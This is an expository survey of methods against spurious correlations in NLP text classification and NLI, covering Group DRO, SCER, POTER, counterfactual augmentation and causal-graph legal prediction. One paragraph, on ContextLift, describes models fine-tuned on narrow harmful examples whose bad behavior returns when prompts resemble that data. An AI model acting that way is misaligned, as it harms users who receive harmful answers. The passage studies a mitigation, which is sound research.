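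The method depends on a bias-only model that captures the shortcut and little else. If it also picks up legitimate knowledge, the main model gets a weaker training signal for learning that knowledge, which is then missing once the developers discard the bias-only model. This may partly explain why product of experts lost accuracy on the ordinary tests in Du and colleagues' comparison. Clark and colleagues also tried raising *b* to a power *g*(*x*), which the main model learns for each example. When *g*(*x*) is near zero, the bias-only model has almost no effect on that example. Without an extra penalty, the main model can learn to keep *g*(*x*) near zero for every example, which turns the method back into ordinary training.

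### Results on MultiNLI and CivilComments

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful recent comparison on text, with results for BERT on both datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent and also includes the CivilComments results from Jo and colleagues. LISA blends pairs of training examples that share a label but differ in the attribute, or share the attribute but differ in the label. The sections below explain SCER and POTER.

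| Method | Group labels for training data | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, worst group (Jo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.9 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Resampling | Yes | 77.2 | 72.3 | 82.2 | 73.3 | – |
| Group DRO | Yes | 81.1 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
| LISA | Yes | 80.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
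| SCER | Yes | 80.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 74.0 | – |
| Just Train Twice | No | – | – | – | – | 69.3 |
| POTER | No | – | – | – | – | 71.0 |

Many of these numbers in both papers come from earlier work, so small differences mean little. The large differences are consistent, since every method here that gives rare groups more influence raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 15 points.

On MultiNLI, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by nine points without lowering average accuracy. Resampling raised it by less and lowered average accuracy by almost four points, but it did better than Group DRO on CivilComments. Part of the reason could be that resampling repeats rare examples more often on MultiNLI. Drawing equally from MultiNLI's six groups means showing the model each of the 1,521 entailments with negation about 23 times per pass through the data, compared with about nine times for each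 example in CivilComments' smallest group.

SCER is Group DRO with an added penalty on the model's internal representation. For each group, it averages the vectors that represent the texts. The difference between groups with the same label but different attributes gives a spurious direction $\Delta_s$. The difference between groups with the same attribute but different labels gives a core direction $\Delta_c$. Park and colleagues prove that, in an idealized case, the error rate in the worst group is normally

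$$\Phi\left(\frac{\beta^\top \Delta_s - \beta^\top \Delta_c}{2\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}\right)$$

where β contains the weights of the last layer, Σ is the covariance of the vectors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Measure both products in units of the square root. If the core term is 4 and the spurious term is 2, the error is Φ(−1), or 16%. Without the spurious term it is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. SCER's penalty therefore rises with the spurious term and falls with the core term.

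The idealized case assumes that each group's vectors follow a normal distribution with the same covariance and that the training data contain almost no exceptions. The penalty also differs slightly from the theorem because it uses the absolute values of the differences between group averages.

Group DRO accounts for 9.2 of the 10.0 points that SCER gains over ERM on MultiNLI. The remaining 0.8 points are within the variation between runs, and so is SCER's 0.3-point lead over LISA on CivilComments. SCER's penalty helped more on colored digits with one group missing from the training data, where worst-group accuracy was 59.6% with SCER and 44.1% with Group DRO.

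Wang and colleagues report 78.7% for ProME on CivilComments, the highest recent figure and 6.5 points above the best earlier method in their comparison. ProME trains without group labels, saves several versions of the model during training, and fits a new last layer to each on balanced validation data. It then keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. The earlier results come from other papers with their own training procedures, so it is unclear how much of the lead is due to the method.

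### Toxic comments are rare in every group

ERM's average accuracy on CivilComments is 85.4% in one paper and 92.1% in the other, which suggests that the papers measure different things. Park and colleagues list 148,304 training comments, and Jo and colleagues list 269,038. The smaller number equals the sum of the 16 group sizes. It apparently leaves out comments that mention no identity and counts a comment twice if it mentions two. Comments about identities are more often toxic, and toxic comments are harder to classify.

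In CivilComments, harmless comments are the majority for all eight identities. With a feature-label imbalance, some identities would be associated with toxicity and others with harmlessness. Jo and colleagues conclude that the 16-group evaluation is closer to a test of class imbalance than of a spurious correlation within each class. The table shows four of the eight identities, and in its last column the toxic comments are weighted so that both labels have the same total weight across the 16 groups.

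| Identity mentioned | Harmless | Toxic | Share toxic | Share toxic after balancing the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 24,292 | 2,446 | 9% | 32% |
| Female | 31,282 | 4,962 | 14% | 43% |
| LGBTQ | 6,155 | 2,265 | 27% | 63% |
| Black | 6,785 | 3,111 | 31% | 68% |

An ordinary model can do badly on toxic comments about any identity because toxic comments are rare. Balancing the labels corrects for this without using the identities. It doesn't remove the shortcut, though, because a mention of Black people still predicts toxicity much better than a mention of Christians. The odds ratio between these two identities is 4.6 both before and after balancing. In Waterbirds, the odds ratio between background and type of bird is about 360, so the shortcut is the main problem there.

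A gain in worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on identity terms. MultiNLI is a better test in this respect because its labels are balanced.

### What happens when labels are wrong

Methods that give more weight to examples with a high loss also give more weight to mislabeled ones. Jo and colleagues designed POTER to avoid this by choosing the weights before any training on the task. POTER uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two datasets by the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.

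POTER needs a small reference set of validation examples, mostly ones on which the shortcut fails. For CivilComments, these are harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that mention none. A pre-trained BERT model turns all the texts into vectors, and the cost of matching two texts is the squared distance between their vectors. Training examples can match only reference examples with the same label. Solving the transport problem gives each training example *i* a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the example had slightly more weight. The weights are then

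$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a small τ makes the weights more unequal. After giving both labels the same total weight and capping the largest weights, the method trains one model in the usual way. A harmless comment that someone labeled toxic will probably be far from the toxic reference comments, so it should get little weight.

On Waterbirds, POTER, which uses optimal transport, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 76.7% when examples were weighted by their distance to the nearest reference examples. Distance weighting can give high weights to many similar training photos that are all close to the same few reference photos. In optimal transport, these photos have to share a limited amount of reference weight.

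Jo and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping a random share of the training labels in CivilComments while keeping the validation labels clean. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the initial model handles badly, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar examples.

| Method | Group labels for training data | No flipped labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
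|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| AFR | No | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| KNN-RAD | No | 69.6 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| POTER | No | 71.0 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 63.1 |

Group DRO lost 19 points at the highest noise level, while the methods that need fewer group labels lost 3 to 8. Only about 18% of the comments in the 16 groups are toxic, so if 30% of all labels are flipped, roughly two thirds of the comments labeled "toxic" are harmless. Group DRO then probably puts much of its weight on groups whose loss is high because their labels are wrong.

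These results seem to depend more on whether a method actively seeks out examples with a high loss than on how many group labels it needs. Just Train Twice uses no group labels for the training data, but on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 2.7% with 30% noise, while Group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. (The figures for Just Train Twice come from an earlier paper.) AFR is also designed to seek out high-loss examples, but Jo and colleagues explain that on noisy CivilComments data, nearly equal weights did best on the validation set. That left AFR with little more than its balancing of the two labels.

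POTER's results also depend on the clean reference set. When 30% of the reference labels were wrong, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%. The results are still relevant to real toxicity data, whose labels are often uncertain.

### Can a balanced shortcut make the task harder to learn?

These methods all assume that a model learns the real task more easily once the shortcut stops predicting the label. Chou and Hoang found cases where the opposite happened. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 as odd or even, with the largest number as the shortcut.

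Chou and Hoang varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in the 16,384 training examples. At 50% it is no better than guessing, which is what balancing aims for. They trained each kind of model 30 times and counted a run as a success if, at any check during training, the model solved all of 2,048 new examples on which the shortcut fails. The table gives the share of successful runs. (An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that selects which positions in the input to draw on.)

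| Model | Shortcut right in 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The smallest models did best when the shortcut was balanced. The largest models never learned the true rule from balanced data, but they usually learned it when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

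Chou and Hoang propose that the models have to master the shortcut first, because the exceptions don't produce much larger gradients than the other examples until then. In a two-layer model, these gradients can build the true rule in parts of the network that the shortcut doesn't use. A one-layer model can't represent both the shortcut and the rule. With a balanced shortcut, neither set of examples ever dominates the gradient.

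The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. At the end of training at 90%, the gradient from an exception was on average 16.8 times as large as that from another example in the largest models. In the smallest models, which never learned the true rule, the ratio was the 8.8 mentioned earlier. Because exceptions are nine times rarer, that ratio gives the two groups about equal total influence. Exceptions therefore gain influence even in models that fail, so this gain can't be enough on its own to produce the true rule.

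This particular shortcut may also be a step toward the solution. To tell whether a sum is odd, a model has to represent whether each number is odd, and learning the shortcut gets it to do this for one of them. Chou and Hoang measured how well the heads' output separated odd from even numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.87. In the two-layer, two-head models, the value was 0.80 with the 90% data when the shortcut was strongest, but only 0.29 at the corresponding point with the balanced data. The models trained on balanced data may have failed because the task was too hard to learn from scratch, not because balance does harm. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, all ten of the largest models learned the rule from balanced data.

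If this is right, imbalance might help with a necessary feature like negation, but not with an irrelevant one like "!!".

Several other results limit the finding. In one task, models had to give the sum's remainder after division by three, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder. A one-layer model did best, succeeding in 50% of runs, compared with at most 27% for any two-layer model. Success was also often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, 21 of the 30 largest models solved every test example at some point, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut.

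Chou and Hoang did not run Group DRO, reweighting or subsampling, so they have not shown that any of these methods backfires. Their models also started from random weights and learned only from one small dataset. BERT learns a great deal about language before it is trained on NLI pairs, and on MultiNLI it did better on the worst group when resampling or Group DRO gave the rare groups more weight.

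## Do edited copies of training examples teach the model what matters?

Editing training examples can supply combinations that are rare or missing in the dataset, while weighting can only repeat examples already there. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of a negative book review, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". An editor can make it positive by replacing "boring" with "interesting" and leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers call the edited copy a counterfactual example, and they call a training set with such copies counterfactually augmented.

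"Free" now occurs once with each label, so a model can use only the edited word to tell which of the two reviews is positive. The table shows the effect of adding an edited copy of each of 100 invented reviews that contain "free".

| Word | Originals, negative / positive | Copies, negative / positive | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| boring | 30 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
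| interesting | 0 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 40 |

The share of reviews containing "free" that are negative falls from 80% to 50%, while "boring" and "interesting" predict the label as well as before. Every other word that the editors leave alone also becomes equally common in negative and positive reviews, so unlike z-filtering, this method doesn't require anyone to list the shortcuts in advance. If only half of the reviews get a copy, "free" appears in 90 negative and 60 positive reviews, so 60% of the reviews containing it are still negative.

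### Human edits

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 IMDb film reviews. Two workers revised each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. The two workers' edits to the same review overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so there is evidently more than one way to reverse a review's label.

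For NLI, workers started from SNLI pairs. For each of the two other labels, they wrote one revision that changed only the hypothesis and one that changed only the premise. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set has 6,664 revised pairs and the 1,666 original pairs they came from. Both collections together cost $10,778.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on film reviews. The SVM here is a linear classifier that treats a review as an unordered collection of words.

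| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

In the original reviews, "horror" is correlated with a negative label and "romantic" with a positive one. Workers left these words in place when they edited the reviews to reverse the label, so the correlations are reversed in the revised reviews. An SVM trained on the originals therefore does no better than chance on the revisions, and one trained on the revisions does badly on the originals. An SVM trained on both does well on both tests, and these words hardly affect its predictions.

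BERT relied less on these words to begin with. The revised test also makes the augmented models look better than they are, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews, and BERT can tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Texts from other sources are a fairer test. Training on the combined set instead of 3,400 original reviews raised BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 4.1 on Yelp reviews and 3.6 on tweets.

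The NLI results were more mixed. BERT trained on the augmented set scored 64.6% on pairs with revised premises, compared with 44.6% after training on equally many ordinary pairs, but it scored lower on SNLI itself (73.5%, compared with 77.8%). A hypothesis-only model fell from 60.2% to 44.0%, because each original hypothesis now occurs with three premises and all three labels. However, training on 500,000 ordinary pairs gave a higher score on revised hypotheses (74.3%) than training on the augmented set (69.6%).

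### Why editing can work

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain these gains. A hidden confounder *z* affects a causal feature $x_1$ and a non-causal feature $x_2$, and only $x_1$ affects the outcome *y*:

$$x_2 \leftarrow z \rightarrow x_1 \rightarrow y$$

If the model observes $x_1$ exactly, least-squares regression gives $x_2$ no weight. Suppose instead that it observes $x_1$ with measurement noise of variance *s*. With every arrow of strength 1 and every other source of variation of variance 1, their general formula reduces to

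$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s}{3 + 2s}$$

At *s* = 3, both features get a weight of one third. The non-causal feature is useful because it carries information about *z*, and therefore about the part of $x_1$ that the noise hides. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has an effect similar to that of measurement noise.

An editor sets $x_1$ without regard to *z*. This removes the correlation between $x_2$ and *y*, so $w_2$ is zero however large *s* is. If causation runs the other way, so that the writer's opinion causes the wording, a model uses $x_2$ even without noise, because the wording doesn't fully reveal the opinion. Editing removes the correlation between $x_2$ and *y* in this case too.

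If this account is right, replacing the edited words in the training data with random words should lower accuracy most on texts from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should lower accuracy less on those texts, or even raise it. An SVM trained on film reviews lost about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp when the edited words were replaced. When the unedited words were replaced, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and by 13.6 when the unedited words were. The predicted pattern did not appear when the words were selected using the model's attention or gradients instead of by people.

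These results support the claim that people edit the words that matter. They don't show that editing 1,700 reviews is a better use of money than collecting 1,700 new ones, or that the editors changed everything that matters.

### When editors leave causes out

An editor needs to change only one thing to reverse a label, and whatever stays the same can't predict the label within that pair, even if it is legitimate evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children are eating something, and an editor turns it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, so the pair doesn't show that it matters, although changing it to "three" would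 also have produced a contradiction.

They formalize this with a label *y* that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal features have mean $y\mu_r$, the shortcut features have mean $y\mu_s$, and all have variance 1. A complete edit moves the causal features by $-2y\mu_r$, to the mean of the other class, and leaves the shortcut alone. An incomplete edit moves only some of the causal features, whose part of the mean is $\mu_{r1}$. Let both $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1, and let *k* = ‖μ<sub>r1</sub>‖² be the edited share of the causal signal. Least-squares regression then gives each kind of feature its mean times one of these factors:

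| Training data | Edited causal features | Unedited causal features | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| With complete edits | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| With incomplete edits | 1/(1 + *k*) | 0 | 0 |

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the scores of the ideal model (the one in the second row), on test data where the shortcut is random. For the originals, this error is 1/6. For incomplete edits, it is

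$$\frac{1 - k}{2(1 + k)}$$

If the edits cover 20% of the causal signal, the error is 0.33, twice as high as with no edits. If they cover 80%, it is 0.06. The errors with and without edits are equal at *k* = 0.5. Joshi and He give 0.767 as the break-even point, which doesn't follow from their stated assumptions. Narrow edits can thus increase the error even though they remove the shortcut completely.

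To test this on real data, they sorted the edits into types and trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edited copies of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show percent accuracy on different types of edited test pairs.

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
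| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swapped | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on swaps or insertions did well on their own type of edit but mostly worse than the baseline on the others. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that type includes many of the others. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the losses were smaller, and training on word swaps beat the baseline on every type of edit. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples there were edited copies, so the model still trained on plenty of ordinary examples.

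The variety of edits seems to matter more than the number of edited pairs. With the total fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But when they added more edited pairs with the usual mix of edit types, ordinary SNLI pairs gave better results beyond about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model. Replacing ordinary pairs with edited ones changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

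Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the full augmented set with the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. RoBERTa did no better on MultiNLI when trained on the augmented set. One likely reason is that a lightly edited copy adds little new language. The augmented set contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

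The contrast with film reviews fits Joshi and He's argument. A review usually expresses its opinion in several places, so an editor has to change several causal features, while a short hypothesis often needs only one change. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) also fits the argument. It generated looser, larger edits of film reviews by machine, and models trained on them beat models trained on human edits in most tests on data from other sources.

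### Edits can strengthen a shortcut

Editors' habits can also strengthen a shortcut. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. On MultiNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 55.7% after training with edited data and 63.3% after training with ordinary data. Huang and colleagues also found that training with edited data gave worse results on a negation test, even compared with training on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

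The invented dataset of 1,000 NLI pairs shows how this can happen. Suppose editors rewrite every hypothesis. They turn 184 of the 460 non-contradictions without negation into contradictions by adding "not", remove the negation from the 200 contradictions that have it, and change other words in the remaining hypotheses. Or suppose they rewrite every premise and leave the hypotheses unchanged.

| Dataset | Contradictions with / without negation | Others with / without negation | Negation rule scores |
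|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 / 300 | 40 / 460 | 66% |
| With rewritten hypotheses | 424 / 576 | 40 / 960 | 69% |
| With rewritten premises | 240 / 760 | 240 / 760 | 50% |

Rewriting hypotheses raises the share of contradictions among pairs with negation from 83% to 91%. Rewriting premises removes the correlation completely, because each hypothesis occurs once with each of the two labels. It can still leave artifacts in the premises.

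### Automatic edits

A program could make edited copies with little human work, but it needs a way to choose which words to change. Wang and Culotta start with the words that a logistic regression weights most heavily. For each review containing one of these words, they remove the word and search for a review with the opposite label whose remaining text is nearly the same. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match almost perfectly, which suggests that "amazing" is causal. "Free" is less likely to have such a match. On IMDb, human annotators agreed with 27 of the method's 32 selections.

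The program then replaces every causal word in a review with an antonym from a dictionary and reverses the label. To filter out bad antonyms, it accepts one only if the first classifier gives it the opposite sign from the original word. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression in percent.

| Added copies | IMDb, original test | IMDb, human-edited test | Kindle, original test | Kindle, human-edited test |
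|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Automatic, words chosen by the program | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Automatic, words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

In the Kindle data, the weight of "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92 but didn't reach zero, presumably because reviews without a causal word get no edited copy. Automatic edits based on a list of fewer than 300 words worked almost as well on the edited IMDb reviews as 1,707 human revisions. Wang and Culotta attribute the lower scores on the original tests to the loss of useful spurious correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because human edits weakened the same correlations without lowering the IMDb score. Faulty automatic edits probably also lowered the scores.

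*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) argues that even a nonsensical edited copy can help if the inserted words fit the new label, because it still strengthens the link between those words and the label while weakening other links.

Language models can write more natural edits. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied them to SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a small pre-trained model. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. To find artifacts, he changed the LMI score from an earlier section so that very common phrases count for less:

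$$\text{LF-LMI}(w, y) = \log n(w, y) \cdot \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here *n*(*w*, *y*) is the number of examples that contain the word pair *w* and have the label *y*. For the contradiction label, ordinary LMI ranks "in the" highest, while the new score ranks "nobody is" highest.

He then selected 14,631 training pairs with high-scoring word pairs and had GPT-5 mini make a small change to each premise, keeping the hypothesis fixed. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether each edit was small and natural and fitted its new label, and he kept only the edits that passed both models' checks. He also checked some of the validation pairs by hand. Simple fine-tuning used only the selected pairs and their edited copies. Dynamic balanced sampling added an equal number of random SNLI pairs and drew new ones for each of the three passes.

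| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on edited set | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Plus fine-tuning on selected pairs and copies only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Plus dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary data kept the gain on edited pairs and avoided most of the loss on SNLI. Román Jaimes attributes that loss to forgetting. Class imbalance may also have contributed. The edits never produce a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the selected pairs and their edited copies are neutral.

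The same imbalance preserves some shortcuts. In SNLI, all pairs containing "tall human" are neutral, compared with a third of pairs overall. In the edited data, half of the pairs containing the phrase are neutral, compared with a sixth overall. In both datasets, pairs with the phrase are therefore three times as likely to be neutral as the average pair.

The gain of 17.5 points in the last column is also hard to generalize. The edited set has only 936 pairs and comes from the same procedure as the training copies, so a model could benefit from learning how GPT-5 mini edits. GPT-5 mini was also one of the two judges, and both had instructions to assume that the scene contains only what the premise mentions. Under that rule, a hypothesis that adds a person is a contradiction, though by SNLI's usual standard it could be neutral.

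Newer methods revise or check the edits. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edit repeatedly in response to feedback. On average, the edits changed the label nearly twice as often as with a single attempt, but the process took much longer and changed more words. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) generates edited answers to train small models that decide whether an answer meets a criterion. An auditing model compares the original and edited answers in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if both verdicts fit the labels. This catches cases where the auditor prefers whichever answer comes first.

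### Adding the shortcut to other examples

A developer can also add the shortcut to examples that lack it and keep their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for reward models, which learn from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It adds a suspected shortcut, such as jargon or vagueness, to the rejected answer and leaves the preference label unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs brought the models' preferences closer to people's, with the largest improvements for jargon and vagueness. The developer has to identify the shortcut first but doesn't have to find and edit the causal features.

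*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) avoids having to name the shortcut feature. It studies models that learn bad behavior from a narrow set of harmful examples. Developers can mix in generic safety examples, but the bad behavior returns when a prompt resembles the harmful training data, because that context has only occurred with harmful answers. ContextLift duplicates half of the safety examples, inserts a sentence from a random training prompt into each duplicate, and leaves the good answer unchanged. If there were 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safety examples, and every inserted sentence came from a harmful example, the share of harmful answers in that context would fall from 100% to 67%.

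## Can the causal part of each training text be separated from the rest?

Edited copies leave a shortcut in the text and weaken it by pairing it with another label. Developers could instead hide the non-causal part of each text from the model, but they would need a reliable way to separate it from the causal part.

### A causal graph for court judgments

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, tried to separate the causal part in legal judgment prediction, where a model reads the facts of a case and predicts the court's decision. The law limits which facts may affect a judgment, so the causal part should be easier to define here than in most texts. Their causal graph is the one from the first section, *N* → *T* ← *C* → *Y*, where *T* is the case description and *Y* is the judgment. In their example, "Bob, a 47 years old European white male, robbed Alice of her car", the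 robbery is the causal information *C*. Bob's age, race and gender belong to *N*, as do the function words.

Chen and colleagues write that *N* must be independent of *Y*, but they also allow *N* to correlate with *C*. *N* will then normally correlate with *Y* too, because *C* determines *Y*. The law requires only that *N* make no further difference to *Y* once *C* is known.

In their example of data imbalance, male robbers receive heavier sentences than female ones because the men cause more serious damage, and a model learns to predict the sentence from gender instead of the damage. The numbers in the table are invented and based on the assumption that judges consider only the damage.

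| Robbers | Serious damage, heavy sentence | Minor damage, light sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 40 |
| 100 women | 20 | 80 |

A model that predicts heavy sentences for men and light ones for women is right in 140 of the 200 cases, or 70%. A model that recognizes the damage is right in all 200, so using gender as well would not improve its accuracy.

This correlation comes from the link between gender and damage, so better sampling would not remove it. Chen and colleagues call it selection bias and say that random sampling causes it, but a random sample reproduces the proportions in the population, and a complete archive of robberies would contain the same correlation. In the keyword export from an earlier section, by contrast, the export rule created a correlation that did not exist on the site.

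They then argue that training rarely finds the right solution. They claim that 11 of the 25 possible causal graphs allow a model to bring the training loss to zero, and that only one of these is correct. There are exactly 25 ways to connect three variables with arrows without forming a loop, which is presumably where the total comes from. They show the 11 graphs in a diagram but don't derive them.

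The count is hard to defend. Whether a rule can reach zero loss depends on the data as well as the graph. In the table, a model that uses only gender gets 60 cases wrong, and could fit them only by memorizing other details. A classifier also doesn't represent the direction of every arrow, so two graphs that differ only in whether *C* causes *N* or *N* causes *C* can correspond to the same classifier. Even a correct count would not give the probability that training ends at each solution. The weaker claim that several rules can fit the same training data is sound and doesn't need the count.

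### Turning a description into triples

To find *C*, Chen and colleagues use open information extraction, a technique that pulls statements out of sentences as triples of subject, predicate and object. The procedure has these steps:

1. A coreference tool finds the expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as "the first applicant" and "she".
2. The extraction tool turns the sentences into triples. Subjects and objects become the nodes of a graph, and predicates become the arrows between them.
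3. The program merges nodes that share a referent or have similar names. It measures the similarity of names by word overlap, with rare words counting for more.
4. It discards a new triple if it overlaps too much with the triples already in the graph.

The method treats whatever remains as causal. From the robbery sentence, it would probably keep "Bob – robbed – Alice" and drop the description of Bob between the commas, which is the desired result.

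But the tool selects text by its grammar. If the example had read "Bob is a 47-year-old white man. He robbed Alice of her car", the first sentence would also yield a triple, and Bob's race would count as causal. In either version, the names "Bob" and "Alice" reveal both people's gender, as do pronouns. A graph limited to subjects, predicates and objects can also lose a word like "accidentally", which may decide a criminal case.

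*Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, a revised version published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, includes an example from a human rights case. The applicant had received one allowance and was entitled to two other payments, and all three facts appear in the graph. The graph omits an authority's refusal to reimburse her, which is also in the text and seems the most likely of these facts to matter in a complaint against a state. The graph may be simplified, but the example shows that it is hard to judge a sentence's legal relevance from its form.

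### Mixing the graph with the text

The first of their two methods, CIESAM, gives the model both the original text and the graph. The program counts how often each phrase occurs, goes through the graph from node to node with these counts as weights, and writes it out as a sequence of words. If *X* represents the text and $X_g$ this sequence, the output is

$$Y' = \text{LegalBERT}\big(\beta X + (1-\beta) X_g\big)$$

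where β is between 0 and 1. (Legal-BERT is a version of BERT pre-trained on legal documents.) As long as β is above zero, all the non-causal information in *X* is still there. If the program adds the two sequences position by position, as the formula suggests, it also averages the fifth word of the text with the fifth word of the graph, which may have nothing to do with it. Chen and colleagues mention using two Legal-BERT encoders, so the actual procedure may differ.

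### Rescaling attention

The other method, CASAM, changes the model's attention. In a transformer, each word collects information from the other words. The model computes a score $S_{ij}$ for how much word *i* should draw on word *j*, and the softmax function turns the scores for each word into positive weights that sum to 1. CASAM uses a matrix *A*, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the graph connects the two words and 0 otherwise, and replaces the scores with

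$$S' = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\, S \odot A$$

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. A connected pair keeps its score, and the score of any other pair is multiplied by α. Chen and colleagues intend this to restrict the exchange between causal and non-causal words.

This works only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it toward zero. The table shows a word that attends to two others with equal scores but is connected to only one of them in the graph.

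| α | Scores before (connected, unconnected) | Scores after | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 | 82%, 18% |
| 0.5 | −2, −2 | −2, −1 | 27%, 73% |
| 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 95%, 5% |
| 0 | −2, −2 | −2, 0 | 12%, 88% |

In the second and fourth rows, CASAM increases the weight of the word it should suppress. Ordinary attention would give the same weights in all four rows, because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Under CASAM, whether a word gains or loses weight depends on the constant. Subtracting a fixed amount from every unconnected score would avoid the problem.

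For a word outside the graph, the rescaling shrinks all attention scores by the same factor, so the word's attention becomes more even but doesn't shift toward causal words. BERT models usually make their prediction from a special marker at the start of the text. No triple contains this marker, so the same happens to it unless the program treats it separately.

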